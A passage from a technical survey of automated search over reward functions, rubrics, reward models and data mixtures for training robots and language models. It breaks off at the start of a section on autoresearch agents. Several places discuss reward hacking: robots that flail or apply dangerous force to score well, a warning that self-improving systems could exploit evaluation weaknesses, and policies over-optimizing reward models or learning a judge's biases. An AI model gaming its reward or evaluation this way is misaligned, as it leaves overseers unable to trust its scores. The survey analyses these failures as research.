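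Nine of the 67 humanoid clips reached at least 75% of the score needed for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm was at fault, the team wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable scores, so the benchmark's reward was at fault. In another test, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study was small, with two raters from the same team, but these failures are hard to dispute.

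According to The Decoder, Meta's hyperagents researchers also warn that such systems could exploit weaknesses in an evaluation without getting better at the task. A more powerful search could make this worse because it is better at finding whatever scores well.

Replacing the fitness score with a vision-language model's rating avoids some of these faults but adds others. Contact force and speed are hard to see in a few video frames. For poor and middling policies in the BIRD study, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were. For the best policies, the model's average error almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its ratings become less useful for picking the best policy as a search finds better ones.

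Ma and colleagues instead had a person describe what was wrong with a humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward in response. Twenty people compared videos of the resulting robot with videos of one trained on Eureka's original best reward, and a large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments. Its gait was safer and steadier, but it ran a little slower, so a fitness score based on speed would have ranked it lower.

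## Searching for reward models and rubrics for language models

Researchers use reward models and rubrics to score language model answers that no simple program can score. A simulator can measure whether two robot hands have lifted a pot, the kind of score Eureka used, but it can't measure whether medical advice is clear and complete. Recent work searches for better rubrics, or better formulas for combining several checks, and then trains language models with them. The gains are most convincing on tasks where a program can check the answer. On open-ended tasks, the final judge is often the same model that supplied the training reward, or a closely related one, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

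### How reward models and rubrics score answers

A reward model is usually a language model with a changed last layer, so that it outputs one number instead of the next word. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The loss has the same Bradley–Terry form as DPO's, but uses the reward model's own score $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

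If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$ and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31, the loss rises to 1.17, and the next update changes the scores more than twice as strongly. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the loss, which depends only on their difference, so a reward model learns how much better one answer is than the other but not how good either one is.

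A rubric does the same job with written criteria. A language model, called the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns. The criteria are readable, but their number and weights can let a wrong answer outscore a correct one. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one criterion for correctness and two for style. The correct answer, "Canberra", meets only the correctness criterion and scores 1/3, while a wrong answer in the preferred style scores 2/3.

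### Searchable parts of a reward model or rubric

A search could change any of these parts:

- the training data of a reward model, meaning the pairs and their labels;
- the loss;
- the architecture, meaning the design of the network that produces the score;
- the criteria in a rubric;
- the weights of the criteria;
- the program that combines several signals into one reward.

Little published work searches directly over the losses or architectures of reward models. DiscoPOP comes closest, but Lu and colleagues used the losses they found to train policies, not separate reward models. Research agents have also worked on whole reward models. Bertran and colleagues gave agents a reward model to improve, and Anthropic's automated alignment researchers trained preference classifiers from weak labels. Most searches change the criteria, the weights or the program that combines the scores, which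 a language model can rewrite without training a new reward model.

### Why ranking accuracy is not enough

The easiest way to test a reward model is to check how often it ranks held-out pairs of answers correctly. But those answers are fixed, whereas reinforcement learning trains the policy to write answers that score well. The reward model will overrate some of these, and the overrated answers may be unlike any in the test pairs.

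Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, the gold score followed

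$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and is back to zero when $d$ is 10. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\beta\log d$ in place of $\beta d$. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment measured how policies exploit differences between two reward models, not between a reward model and people.

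*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder ranking test. Most of its questions come with four answers, only one of them good, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the good one highest. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores tracked the results of best-of-n sampling closely, but tracked those of reinforcement learning less well. Reward models with low scores trained poor policies, but a high score didn't guarantee a good policy, especially when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Best-of-n picks among answers that the original model already writes, which may explain why a fixed test predicts its results better.

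### DERL: training the model that proposes rewards

The safest way to judge a reward is to train a policy with it and test the policy. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DERL, which does this for every candidate reward. DERL also uses the results to train the language model that proposes the rewards, whereas Eureka's language model learned only through its prompt. DERL's model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has half a billion parameters and writes arithmetic formulas that combine four simple checks.

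The main tests were ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The first check, $g_1$, is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The agent also labels each action with a purpose, such as exploring or planning, and a program checks whether the label fits. The averages of these checks over the first, middle and last third of the actions are $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$. One formula from the search was

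$$R=g_1+\frac{g_2\,g_3}{2}-\frac{g_4}{3}$$

A successful attempt with $g_2=0.5$, $g_3=1$ and $g_4=0$ therefore earns 1.25. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The proposer writes eight formulas.
2. GRPO trains a separate policy with each formula on 80% of the training tasks.
3. Software measures each policy's success rate on the other 20%.
4. GRPO updates the proposer so that formulas with above-average success rates become more likely.

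The update of the proposer's weights $\psi$ follows

$$\nabla_\psi J=\mathbb{E}\big[v(\phi)\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(\phi)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a formula, $\pi_\psi(\phi)$ is the probability that the proposer writes it and $v(\phi)$ is the success rate. DiscoRL's meta-gradient has to differentiate through the agents' training, but this one needs only the final score.

After 5 to 16 rounds, Cheng and colleagues take the formula with the best validation score in the last round, train a new policy on all the training tasks and test it on tasks the search never used. A variant, DERL-full, splits training into stages and finds a formula for each. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies with 1.5 billion parameters. The rates are averages over four seeds, except those for RLVMR, a hand-designed reward, which come from earlier work. For the "new kinds" columns, the search and training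 left out whole categories of task.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar kinds | ALFWorld, new kinds | ScienceWorld, familiar kinds | ScienceWorld, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four checks | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

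On familiar kinds of ALFWorld task, DERL's lead over the plain average is small enough to be due to chance, but on new kinds its success rate is more than double the plain average's. DERL-full scores nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, but its score drops sharply on new kinds, where it does about as well as ordinary DERL.

In one logged ALFWorld run, the proposer seems to have learned mainly to avoid broken formulas. The average validation score rose from 0.44 to 0.87 in four rounds, but the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. The formula above scored 0.859 in the second round and 0.898 in the fourth, a difference almost as large as the gaps between most working formulas. With that much noise, the search can separate working formulas from broken ones but can hardly rank the working ones.

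A comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gives better evidence that training the proposer helps. Each search used 56 training runs. DERL's final policy solved 79.2% of the test problems. Random formulas from the untrained proposer led to 76.5%, GPT-4o prompted in the style of Eureka led to 77.2%, and rewarding only correct answers led to 75.8%. These figures average three training seeds, but the searches don't appear to have been repeated, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the gain for a 3-billion-parameter model was smaller, from 59.1% to 60.5%.

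DERL uses the same success check in the search and the final test, but the check compares answers or reads the state of the environment, so a policy can't pass it through style alone. It is still unclear whether the formulas help other models. Cheng and colleagues suggest searching with a small policy and then training a large one, but have not tried it.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, also searched for mathematics rewards. They used the language model Kimi K2 to write 50 reward functions and added these one at a time to three fixed rewards. The best combination raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.8% to 66.0% on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. They had ranked the functions on the same questions, so the result had no held-out evaluation.

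Selection bias can't explain all of the 22-point gain. The choice of questions and the training seed together shift a score by roughly 2 points, so picking the best of about 50 might add 5 points. The cause of the gain is less certain. As a control, Ahmadi and colleagues combined five functions at random, and training collapsed, which they take as evidence that the ranked feedback produced the improvement. But one of the five had already ruined training on its own, so the control shows that one bad reward can spoil a sum. Testing the feedback would require functions that Kimi K2 wrote without seeing any scores.

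### Rubrics on Trial: testing criteria on synthetic answers

Training a policy for every candidate would cost far too much if each question needs its own rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* compares synthetic answers instead. For each question, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash starts with an empty rubric and proposes a criterion to add, or splits a broad criterion into narrower ones. A new criterion has to pass two tests:

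1. The model writes an answer that meets the whole rubric, including the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it breaks the new criterion. The edit must make the answer worse.
2. The model writes the best answer it can that breaks the new criterion, then edits it to meet the criterion. The edit must make the answer better.

The second test catches unnecessary criteria. For example, suppose a question asks which of several numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in two separate steps. In the first test, removing the steps leaves only "(C)", which is worse, so the criterion passes. In the second, the model explains in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the search rejects the criterion.

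Yang and colleagues prove that comparing answers can replace training under idealised conditions. Suppose reinforcement learning produced a policy $q$ that always satisfied the rubric and otherwise stayed as close as possible to the original policy $\pi$. If $S$ is the set of answers that satisfy the rubric, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q,\pi(\cdot|S)\big)-\log\pi(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the closest policy is $\pi$ restricted to $S$. Sampling from $\pi$ and keeping the answers in $S$ would then show what training would produce. This assumption leaves out the problem that Gao and colleagues measured. A real policy can learn to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts, or drift towards answers that meet the rubric but that the original model would almost never have written.

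Yang and colleagues therefore also trained policies with GRPO on questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using rubrics from five methods and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. "Direct" means that a language model writes the rubric in one go, and ChaseTail is the strongest earlier method. Ranking accuracy is the average over nine sets of answer pairs, and the other columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for three policies. All figures are percentages.

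| Source of rubrics | Ranking accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | – | 16.71 | 29.08 | 40.18 |
| Direct | 71.07 | 18.77 | 31.86 | 42.16 |
| TICK | 71.64 | 18.12 | 29.63 | 42.84 |
| RocketEval | 73.26 | 18.41 | 31.89 | 43.86 |
| ChaseTail | 76.01 | 19.43 | 35.73 | 43.71 |
| Rubrics on Trial | 79.24 | 20.56 | 38.54 | 43.95 |

Rubrics that ranked fixed answers more accurately mostly trained better policies, but small differences in ranking accuracy were a less reliable guide. TICK ranked answers slightly better than Direct but trained worse policies in two of three cases. Rubrics on Trial's lead over ChaseTail also shrank to 0.24 points on Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three policies.

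Some of the improvement probably came from longer responses. Without the length correction, the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose by 19.3 points, about twice the corrected gain of 9.5. The ranking gain also depends on which judge applies the rubric. On JudgeBench, one of the ranking benchmarks, the gain over Direct was 11.5 points with GPT-4.1-mini but only 3.1 with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which already did much better with the simple rubrics.

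The search used a DeepSeek model, but GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training reward and GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies. Two models from the same family may share biases, so a policy trained to score higher with one could also score higher with the other without being more helpful. Every set of rubrics had this advantage, so the comparison between rubrics is more reliable than the gains over the untrained policies. Human raters, or a judge from another company, would test those gains better.

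### EvoRubrics: training the rubric writer and the policy together

A fixed rubric can also stop being useful during training. As the policy improves, more of its answers meet every criterion and receive the same score. GRPO updates the policy using differences in score between answers to the same question, so equal scores provide no training signal. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the rubric writer alongside the policy, an approach known as co-evolution. Both start from the same Qwen3 model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each has its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights.

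In each step, the policy writes several answers to a question and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. A rubric's reward gives equal weight to four measures:

- how widely its scores for the answers are spread;
- how different its criteria are from one another;
- how similar it is to a reference rubric supplied with the question;
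- how much the answers improve, according to the reference rubric, when the policy revises them with the new rubric as a guide.

A rubric that scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.22, while one that gives all four 0.9 has a spread of 0. Rewarding spread alone would also favor a rubric that separates answers by something irrelevant, such as length. The reference rubric makes this less likely.

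Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and tested on its 1,000 hardest questions. They also tested on RaR-Medicine, another medical set, and on two general benchmarks, MT-Bench and FollowBench. FollowBench measures how well a model follows detailed instructions. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and cover the first turn. The other scores are percentages.

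| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.48 | 56.04 | 7.82 | 47.76 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 6.04 | 32.50 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.64 | 60.50 | 7.74 | 53.92 |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.00 | 41.70 | 6.55 | 34.47 |

Training on the fixed rubrics raised the HealthBench score but lowered all the others, including the one on the second medical benchmark. Part of that loss came from earlier fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-R1, but reinforcement learning with fixed rubrics made it worse. EvoRubrics avoided most of the loss, although the 8-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score still fell from 8.04 to 7.48.

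The version without reference rubrics came within 3 points of the full method on HealthBench, but elsewhere it did about as badly as training on fixed rubrics. Testing only in the training domain, on HealthBench, would have missed this. When Ding and colleagues kept the rubric writer frozen, the policy still did better than with the reference rubrics, so training the writer isn't the only source of EvoRubrics' advantage.

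The trained rubric writer was 51.9% accurate on RubricBench, a set of fixed answer pairs, which is barely better than guessing. The original model was 48.9% accurate. Yet a policy trained with the trained writer's rubrics did far better on HealthBench. Accuracy on general pairs doesn't reliably predict whether a reward will be useful in a narrow domain.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers both during training and in the final tests. The policy may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly, and the tests can't distinguish that from giving better medical answers. The general benchmarks used new questions but the same judge. A second judge, or physicians who compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, could show which happened. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

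### Co-evolution with a more independent test

A newer method, RACE, has a final test that depends less on the training judge. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first examined EvoLM, an earlier method that alternates between training the policy and the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. The share of test questions whose answers all received the same score rose from 27% after 400 steps to 44% after 1,000, and the policy hardly improved between steps 500 and 1,000.

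RACE skips policy updates on questions where all the answers get nearly equal scores. If the answers to such a question differ, it saves the question for training the rubric writer. It switches to that training once too many questions have uniformly high scores, and returns to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving. One Qwen3-8B model serves as both the policy and the rubric writer, and a smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, is the judge.

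The policies were then tested on eight benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The RACE policy averaged 73.0%, the EvoLM policy 71.3% and a policy trained with a conventional reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, 63.5%. Because answers on these benchmarks can be checked against known solutions, the gains can't come simply from learning to score well with the training judge. They are little evidence of how the methods perform on open-ended answers, for which people need rubrics most, and a comparison with one conventional reward model can't show that rubrics are generally better.

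RACE's rubrics also scored higher than EvoLM's on RewardBench 2, by 49.2% to 46.0% with the training judge and 65.7% to 63.4% with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 result makes it less likely that the rubrics work only with the training judge. But better rubrics alone did not produce a better policy. When the policy trained on every question, including those with nearly equal scores, the rubrics still scored 48.7% on RewardBench 2, but the policy's average fell to 70.8%.

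RACE has no outside check on which answer is better, so its training cannot correct a wrong ranking. To train the rubric writer, it takes the answers that the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and rewards new rubrics for widening the gap in the same direction. If the old rubric scored the worse answer higher, training pushes the new one to increase that answer's lead. If the scores were tied, a fixed rule decides the order. The RewardBench 2 results suggest that the order is right more often than wrong.

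## Data mixtures and data order chosen by small trial runs

Developers of language models must choose what share of the training text comes from each source, such as web pages, code or scientific papers, and the order in which to train on it. Trying many mixtures at full size costs too much, so they train small models on different mixtures and use the most promising one for the large model. A mixture is a list of shares that add up to 1, so it is easier to search over than a reward function or an optimizer, and a simple regression can estimate how well an untried mixture would do. Small runs are fairly good at separating bad mixtures from good ones, but their rankings become unreliable when the learning rate is unsuitable, when the small runs are too short, or when the full run repeats text that the small runs used only once.

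### The cost of trying mixtures

Much of this research uses the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, 17 of which are still available. If their shares are set in steps of 10%, the 17 sources can be combined in more than 5 million ways. The choice of mixture matters a good deal. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models of a billion parameters on different mixtures, and the models' scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, ranged from 18.9 to 33.5.

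Liu and colleagues trained 512 small models with about a million parameters each, on a billion tokens instead of the 25 billion used for a large model. They estimate that all 512 together took about 2% of the compute of one large model. The small runs are useful only if mixtures rank in nearly the same order at both sizes, an assumption the researchers call rank invariance.

### DoReMi: reweighting by excess loss

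Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, find a mixture with only two small runs:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, and keep raising the shares of the sources on which it lags furthest behind the reference model.
3. Average the shares over the whole proxy run and train the large model on the resulting mixture.

The lag is called excess loss. For source $i$ it is the average of $\max(\ell_{\text{proxy}}-\ell_{\text{ref}},\,0)$ over the tokens, where $\ell$ is a model's loss on a token. After each step the share $\alpha_i$ changes by

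$$\alpha_i\;\propto\;\alpha_i\,e^{\eta\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the excess loss and $\eta$ is a step size, set to 1. Suppose three sources start with equal shares and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The factors are 1.65, 1.11 and 1, so the new shares are 44%, 29% and 27%. A small smoothing term keeps any share from reaching zero. Using the proxy's loss alone would favour text that no model can predict, such as random strings. On such text both models have a high loss, so the excess loss is small.

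DoReMi used two small training runs, with models of 280 million parameters, to choose a new mixture for the Pile. It raised the share of the main web source, Pile-CC, from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from ArXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model of 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture predicted text from all 22 sources better than one trained on the default mixture, including sources whose share had shrunk. Its average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, was 6.5 points higher, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small runs took 8% of the large run's compute. DoReMi didn't use the five tasks to choose the mixture, so fitting to those tasks can't explain the gain. But the default shares were a rough human choice, so they are a fairly weak baseline.

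A larger proxy did not give a better mixture. A proxy with a billion parameters gave more weight to OpenWebText than to Pile-CC, another web source. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture had an average log-perplexity of 1.54, compared with 1.40 for the mixture from the smaller proxy and 1.64 for the default (lower is better). Two quite different mixtures can therefore both beat the default. Xie and colleagues suspect that the reweighting works less well in larger proxies.

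### Regression and mixing laws

RegMix trains many small models, each on a fixed random data mixture, and fits a regression that predicts the loss from each data source's share of the mixture. The regression can score a million simulated mixtures in under ten seconds, and RegMix averages the 100 best-scoring ones into the final mixture.

Data mixing laws use a set formula for the regression. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, give the version by Ye and colleagues as

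$$L_i(p)=c_i+b_i\exp\Big(-\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on validation text from source $i$, $p_j$ is the share of source $j$, and $A_{ij}$ measures how much text from $j$ helps with $i$. The constant $c_i$ is the loss that remains however the shares change. Fitting the formula takes at least one more run than there are sources, so two sources need three runs. Here is an invented example with web text and code.

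| Share of code | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.165 | 2.111 | 2.138 |
| 50% | 2.368 | 1.335 | 1.851 |
| 90% | 2.819 | 1.101 | 1.960 |

Raising the share of code from 10% to 50% lowers the loss on code by 0.776. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowers the loss by only 0.234, or 0.30 times as much. The exponential curve that fits these losses is $1+1.5e^{-3p}$, where $p$ is the share of code. The same method gives $2+e^{-2(1-p)}$ for web text. The average of the two curves is lowest at $p=0.56$, so the regression predicts that the best mixture is 56% code, which none of the three runs used.

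A straight line fitted to the three averages would slope downwards, putting the lowest loss at 100% code. The curves predict an average loss of 2.04 there, much worse than for an even split. The example also shows that good mixtures can have very similar losses, since the predicted loss at 56% code is only 0.004 lower than at 50%. The best mixture depends on the validation text, and would be all code if only the loss on code counted.

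Liu and colleagues tested their regressions on mixtures not used for fitting, with the loss on Pile-CC as the score. The predictions of LightGBM, a regression built from decision trees, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of the 64 large models, and the mixture predicted to be best had the lowest loss. A linear regression reached 0.88. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reanalysed these runs and also found that a simple additive formula recovers most of the ranking. However, ranking mixtures is easier than finding the best one, and a purely additive formula would put all the weight on one source unless the shares are limited.

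In further tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters, RegMix beat a mixture chosen by people. It matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the compute.

Papers that propose a new method tend to introduce their own regression and report that it fits well. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found that the best regression depends on the number of runs. With 24 web topics, the exponential formula predicted best given at least 75 runs, about three per topic, while LightGBM needed more than 118 to fit well. They used the exponential formula in developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

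### CLIMB and ClimbMix

Text from a web crawl doesn't come divided into sources, so *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first sorts it by content. It turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar documents into 1,000 clusters, drops the low-quality ones and merges the remaining 240 into about 20.

CLIMB then searches in three rounds, training 64, 32 and 16 small models. After each round, it fits LightGBM to all the results so far and draws the next mixtures from those with the best predicted results. RegMix instead chooses all its trial mixtures in advance, so it trains many models on mixtures that turn out to be poor.

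The search maximized accuracy on validation questions from PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. Diao and colleagues then used the best mixture to train models already trained on 10 trillion tokens for another 40 billion. The table averages their results for a one-billion-parameter model, with separate averages for the three benchmarks used in the search and for three others (ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and SIQA). The last column shows perplexity on encyclopedia text, where lower is better.

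| Mixture | Benchmarks used in the search (%) | Other benchmarks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.1 | 46.8 | 17.82 |
| DoReMi | 70.3 | 48.1 | 15.78 |
| RegMix | 70.4 | 48.3 | 16.19 |
| CLIMB | 71.6 | 49.2 | 15.96 |

CLIMB leads RegMix by 1.2 points on the benchmarks used in the search and by 0.9 on the others, so most of the gain carried over. However, the other benchmarks are similar to those used in the search. All six are multiple-choice tests of common sense or school science, and ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy are the harder and easier parts of the same question set. On perplexity, which is less closely related to the search benchmarks, DoReMi did slightly better than CLIMB.

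A longer training run, on 400 billion tokens, shows the same pattern. The CLIMB model scored an average of 2.0 points higher than Meta's slightly larger Llama-3.2 across 12 benchmarks. More than half of that lead came from the two ARC tests, and the CLIMB model did worse on Lambada and on RACE, a reading test. The two models differ in much more than their data mixture, so the comparison with RegMix is better evidence for the method.

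Diao and colleagues later applied CLIMB to two existing collections, Nemotron-CC and smollm-corpus. They filtered the data, sorted it into 20 clusters totaling 1.2 trillion tokens, searched for a mixture, and published the resulting 400-billion-token dataset as ClimbMix. A billion-parameter model trained from scratch on ClimbMix scored higher on average than models trained on the same number of tokens from other public datasets.

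### Does the ranking hold at full size?

A mixture search should at least beat giving every source an equal share, since that requires no search. Chen, Hu and colleagues compared equal shares (which they call stratified sampling) with five methods on six combinations of sources, using models of 160 million parameters. In the first test, each method could use up to ten full-length runs for its search. In the second, all of a method's search runs together could be at most half as long as one full run. The table shows perplexity relative to equal shares, so positive numbers are worse. DML is the mixing law above, and Skill-It and DoGE adjust the shares during training.

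| Method | Combinations where it beat equal shares | Worst result | Seven sources, full search | Seven sources, short search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | +0.49 | +0.49 | +1.32 |
| DML | 4 of 6 | +1.64 | +1.64 | +11.27 |
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | +0.55 | −0.18 | +0.31 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | +6.90 | +0.70 | +2.34 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | +1.84 | +0.95 | +5.88 |

No method beat equal shares every time. After a short search, all five did worse than equal shares on the largest combination, even though the small and full runs used models of the same size. A difference in training length alone can therefore change the ranking. The mixing law failed by the most, probably because ten very short runs are too few to fit seven sources.

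The longest runs used about 650 million tokens, which is tiny by current standards. The score also gave every source equal weight, which favors equal shares, while DoReMi is designed to reduce the worst excess loss rather than the average. The results justify including equal shares as a baseline, but they don't show that mixture searches fail in larger projects.

The learning rate can also reverse a ranking. In an experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, a small model did better on a web dataset called DCLM than on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. A slightly higher learning rate reversed the result. For a single training step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in validation loss is roughly

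$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\,a+\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 b$$

where $a$ measures how well the gradient from the training data agrees with the gradient on the validation data, and $b$ depends on how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose dataset A has $a=1$ and $b=4$, and dataset B has $a=0.9$ and $b=2$. At $\eta=0.01$, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0089. At $\eta=0.2$, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so B now looks better.

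Wang and colleagues compared 23 datasets that differed in their mixture, filtering or removal of duplicates. They tuned the large models separately for each dataset, as a developer would, but trained the small models at one fixed learning rate. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small-model and large-model results across the datasets was below 0.75. At rates 10 to 100 times lower, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. A model trained at such a low rate learns little, but its loss still reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. The large models had at most a billion parameters, and no run repeated any text.

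Chen, Murray and colleagues found better agreement between small and large models without such low rates. When they ranked mixtures of web topics, the rankings from models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from billion-parameter models, compared with 0.73 for models with only a million parameters. This seems to contradict RegMix, but they say the "1M" model in RegMix's public code has closer to 15 million parameters. They used the same training settings for all their large models, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned theirs for each dataset, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

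A search can overfit to its objective even when the regression behind it is good. Chen, Murray and colleagues found this when the mixture with the lowest predicted loss did worse at a billion parameters than one chosen with a penalty for moving away from the sources' natural proportions. They used the same 52 tasks to fit the regressions and to test the large models, so the experiment doesn't show how either mixture would do on other benchmarks.

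Studies also disagree about whether the best mixture changes with model size. *Domain2Vec* (2025) mixed two sources in several ratios and found almost the same ranking at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters when the validation text was the same, but the rankings varied a lot between validation texts. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best shares shift with scale. At 700 million parameters, a mixture extrapolated to that size beat the one that was best at 200 million. Both results can be right, because widely spaced mixtures can keep their order while the exact optimum moves a little. In the web and code example, a shift of six points around the optimum would hardly matter. At larger sizes, *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model also beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion.

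Repetition is a more serious problem when small runs are used to choose a mixture. Suppose a developer has a billion tokens of excellent text and gives it a 20% share. A trial run of 2 billion tokens uses less than half of it, but a full run of 100 billion tokens reads all of it 20 times. The trial can't reveal the harm from that repetition. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that this is why many mixture experiments don't scale, and predicts the best mixture from small runs that match the full run's number of repeats. Olmix instead caps the share of each source $j$ at $kN_j/R$, where $N_j$ is the number of tokens available from the source, $R$ is the number of tokens in the full run, and $k$ is the maximum number of readings. In the example, a limit of four readings would reduce the share from 20% to 4%.

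### The order of the data

Developers can also change the mixture during training. An early approach, called a curriculum, starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. Developers of language models more commonly save some high-quality text, such as mathematics and reference works, for the last part of training. Diao and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved scores in mathematics, general knowledge and coding. Their own searches suggest that the best mixture depends on the stage of training. The best mixture for further training of an already trained model put most of the weight on a few clusters, while training from scratch needed a more even mixture.

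The learning-rate schedule makes order harder to judge. Diao and colleagues used a schedule that warms up, stays constant for most of the run and then decays. Small trials need less compute with this schedule because several mixtures can start from the same saved model just before the decay. But the model also gets smaller updates from late text. If the rate is constant for the first 80% of a run and then falls in a straight line to zero, the last 5% of the text gets only 0.7% of the summed learning rate. A curriculum that keeps its best text for the very end could therefore waste much of it, but later training also has less chance to overwrite what the model learned from that text. Testing an order with one schedule can't separate these effects. Wang and colleagues leave the design of small trials for curricula to future work.

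Some methods adjust the mixture while the model trains. Aioli, proposed by Chen, Hu and colleagues, repeatedly trains on each source for a short time, measures how the losses change, and raises the shares of the sources that help most. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, by 0.27 points of perplexity on average, and needed no separate search. It also improved 28 of the 30 mixtures found by short searches. *FastMix* (2026) nevertheless describes searches with small models as generally stronger and more stable than adaptive methods, though they need much more compute. RegMix-D, described in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026), combines the two approaches by learning a changing mixture from the loss curves of small runs.

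An experiment with more repeat runs found no clear benefit from adaptive mixtures in reinforcement learning. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared three adaptive methods with a fixed, equal mixture of mathematics, logic and science problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 12 matched seeds. The average gains were 0.16, 0.45 and 0.61 points, and all three 95% confidence intervals included zero. The interval for the largest gain ran from −0.02 to 1.25, so a small benefit remains possible. With only one run per method, any of the three could easily have looked like a real improvement.

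## Autoresearch: agents that rewrite a whole training script

In autoresearch, a language-model agent edits a complete training script and keeps the edits that improve a score. The name comes from a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Every edit needs its own training run, because nothing can predict the effect of arbitrary code changes the way a regression can predict how an untried data mixture would perform. Some of the improvements agents found this way also helped larger models or longer runs, while others depended on the length of the trial runs. In one project, three settings had opposite effects on two datasets.

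### Karpathy's loop

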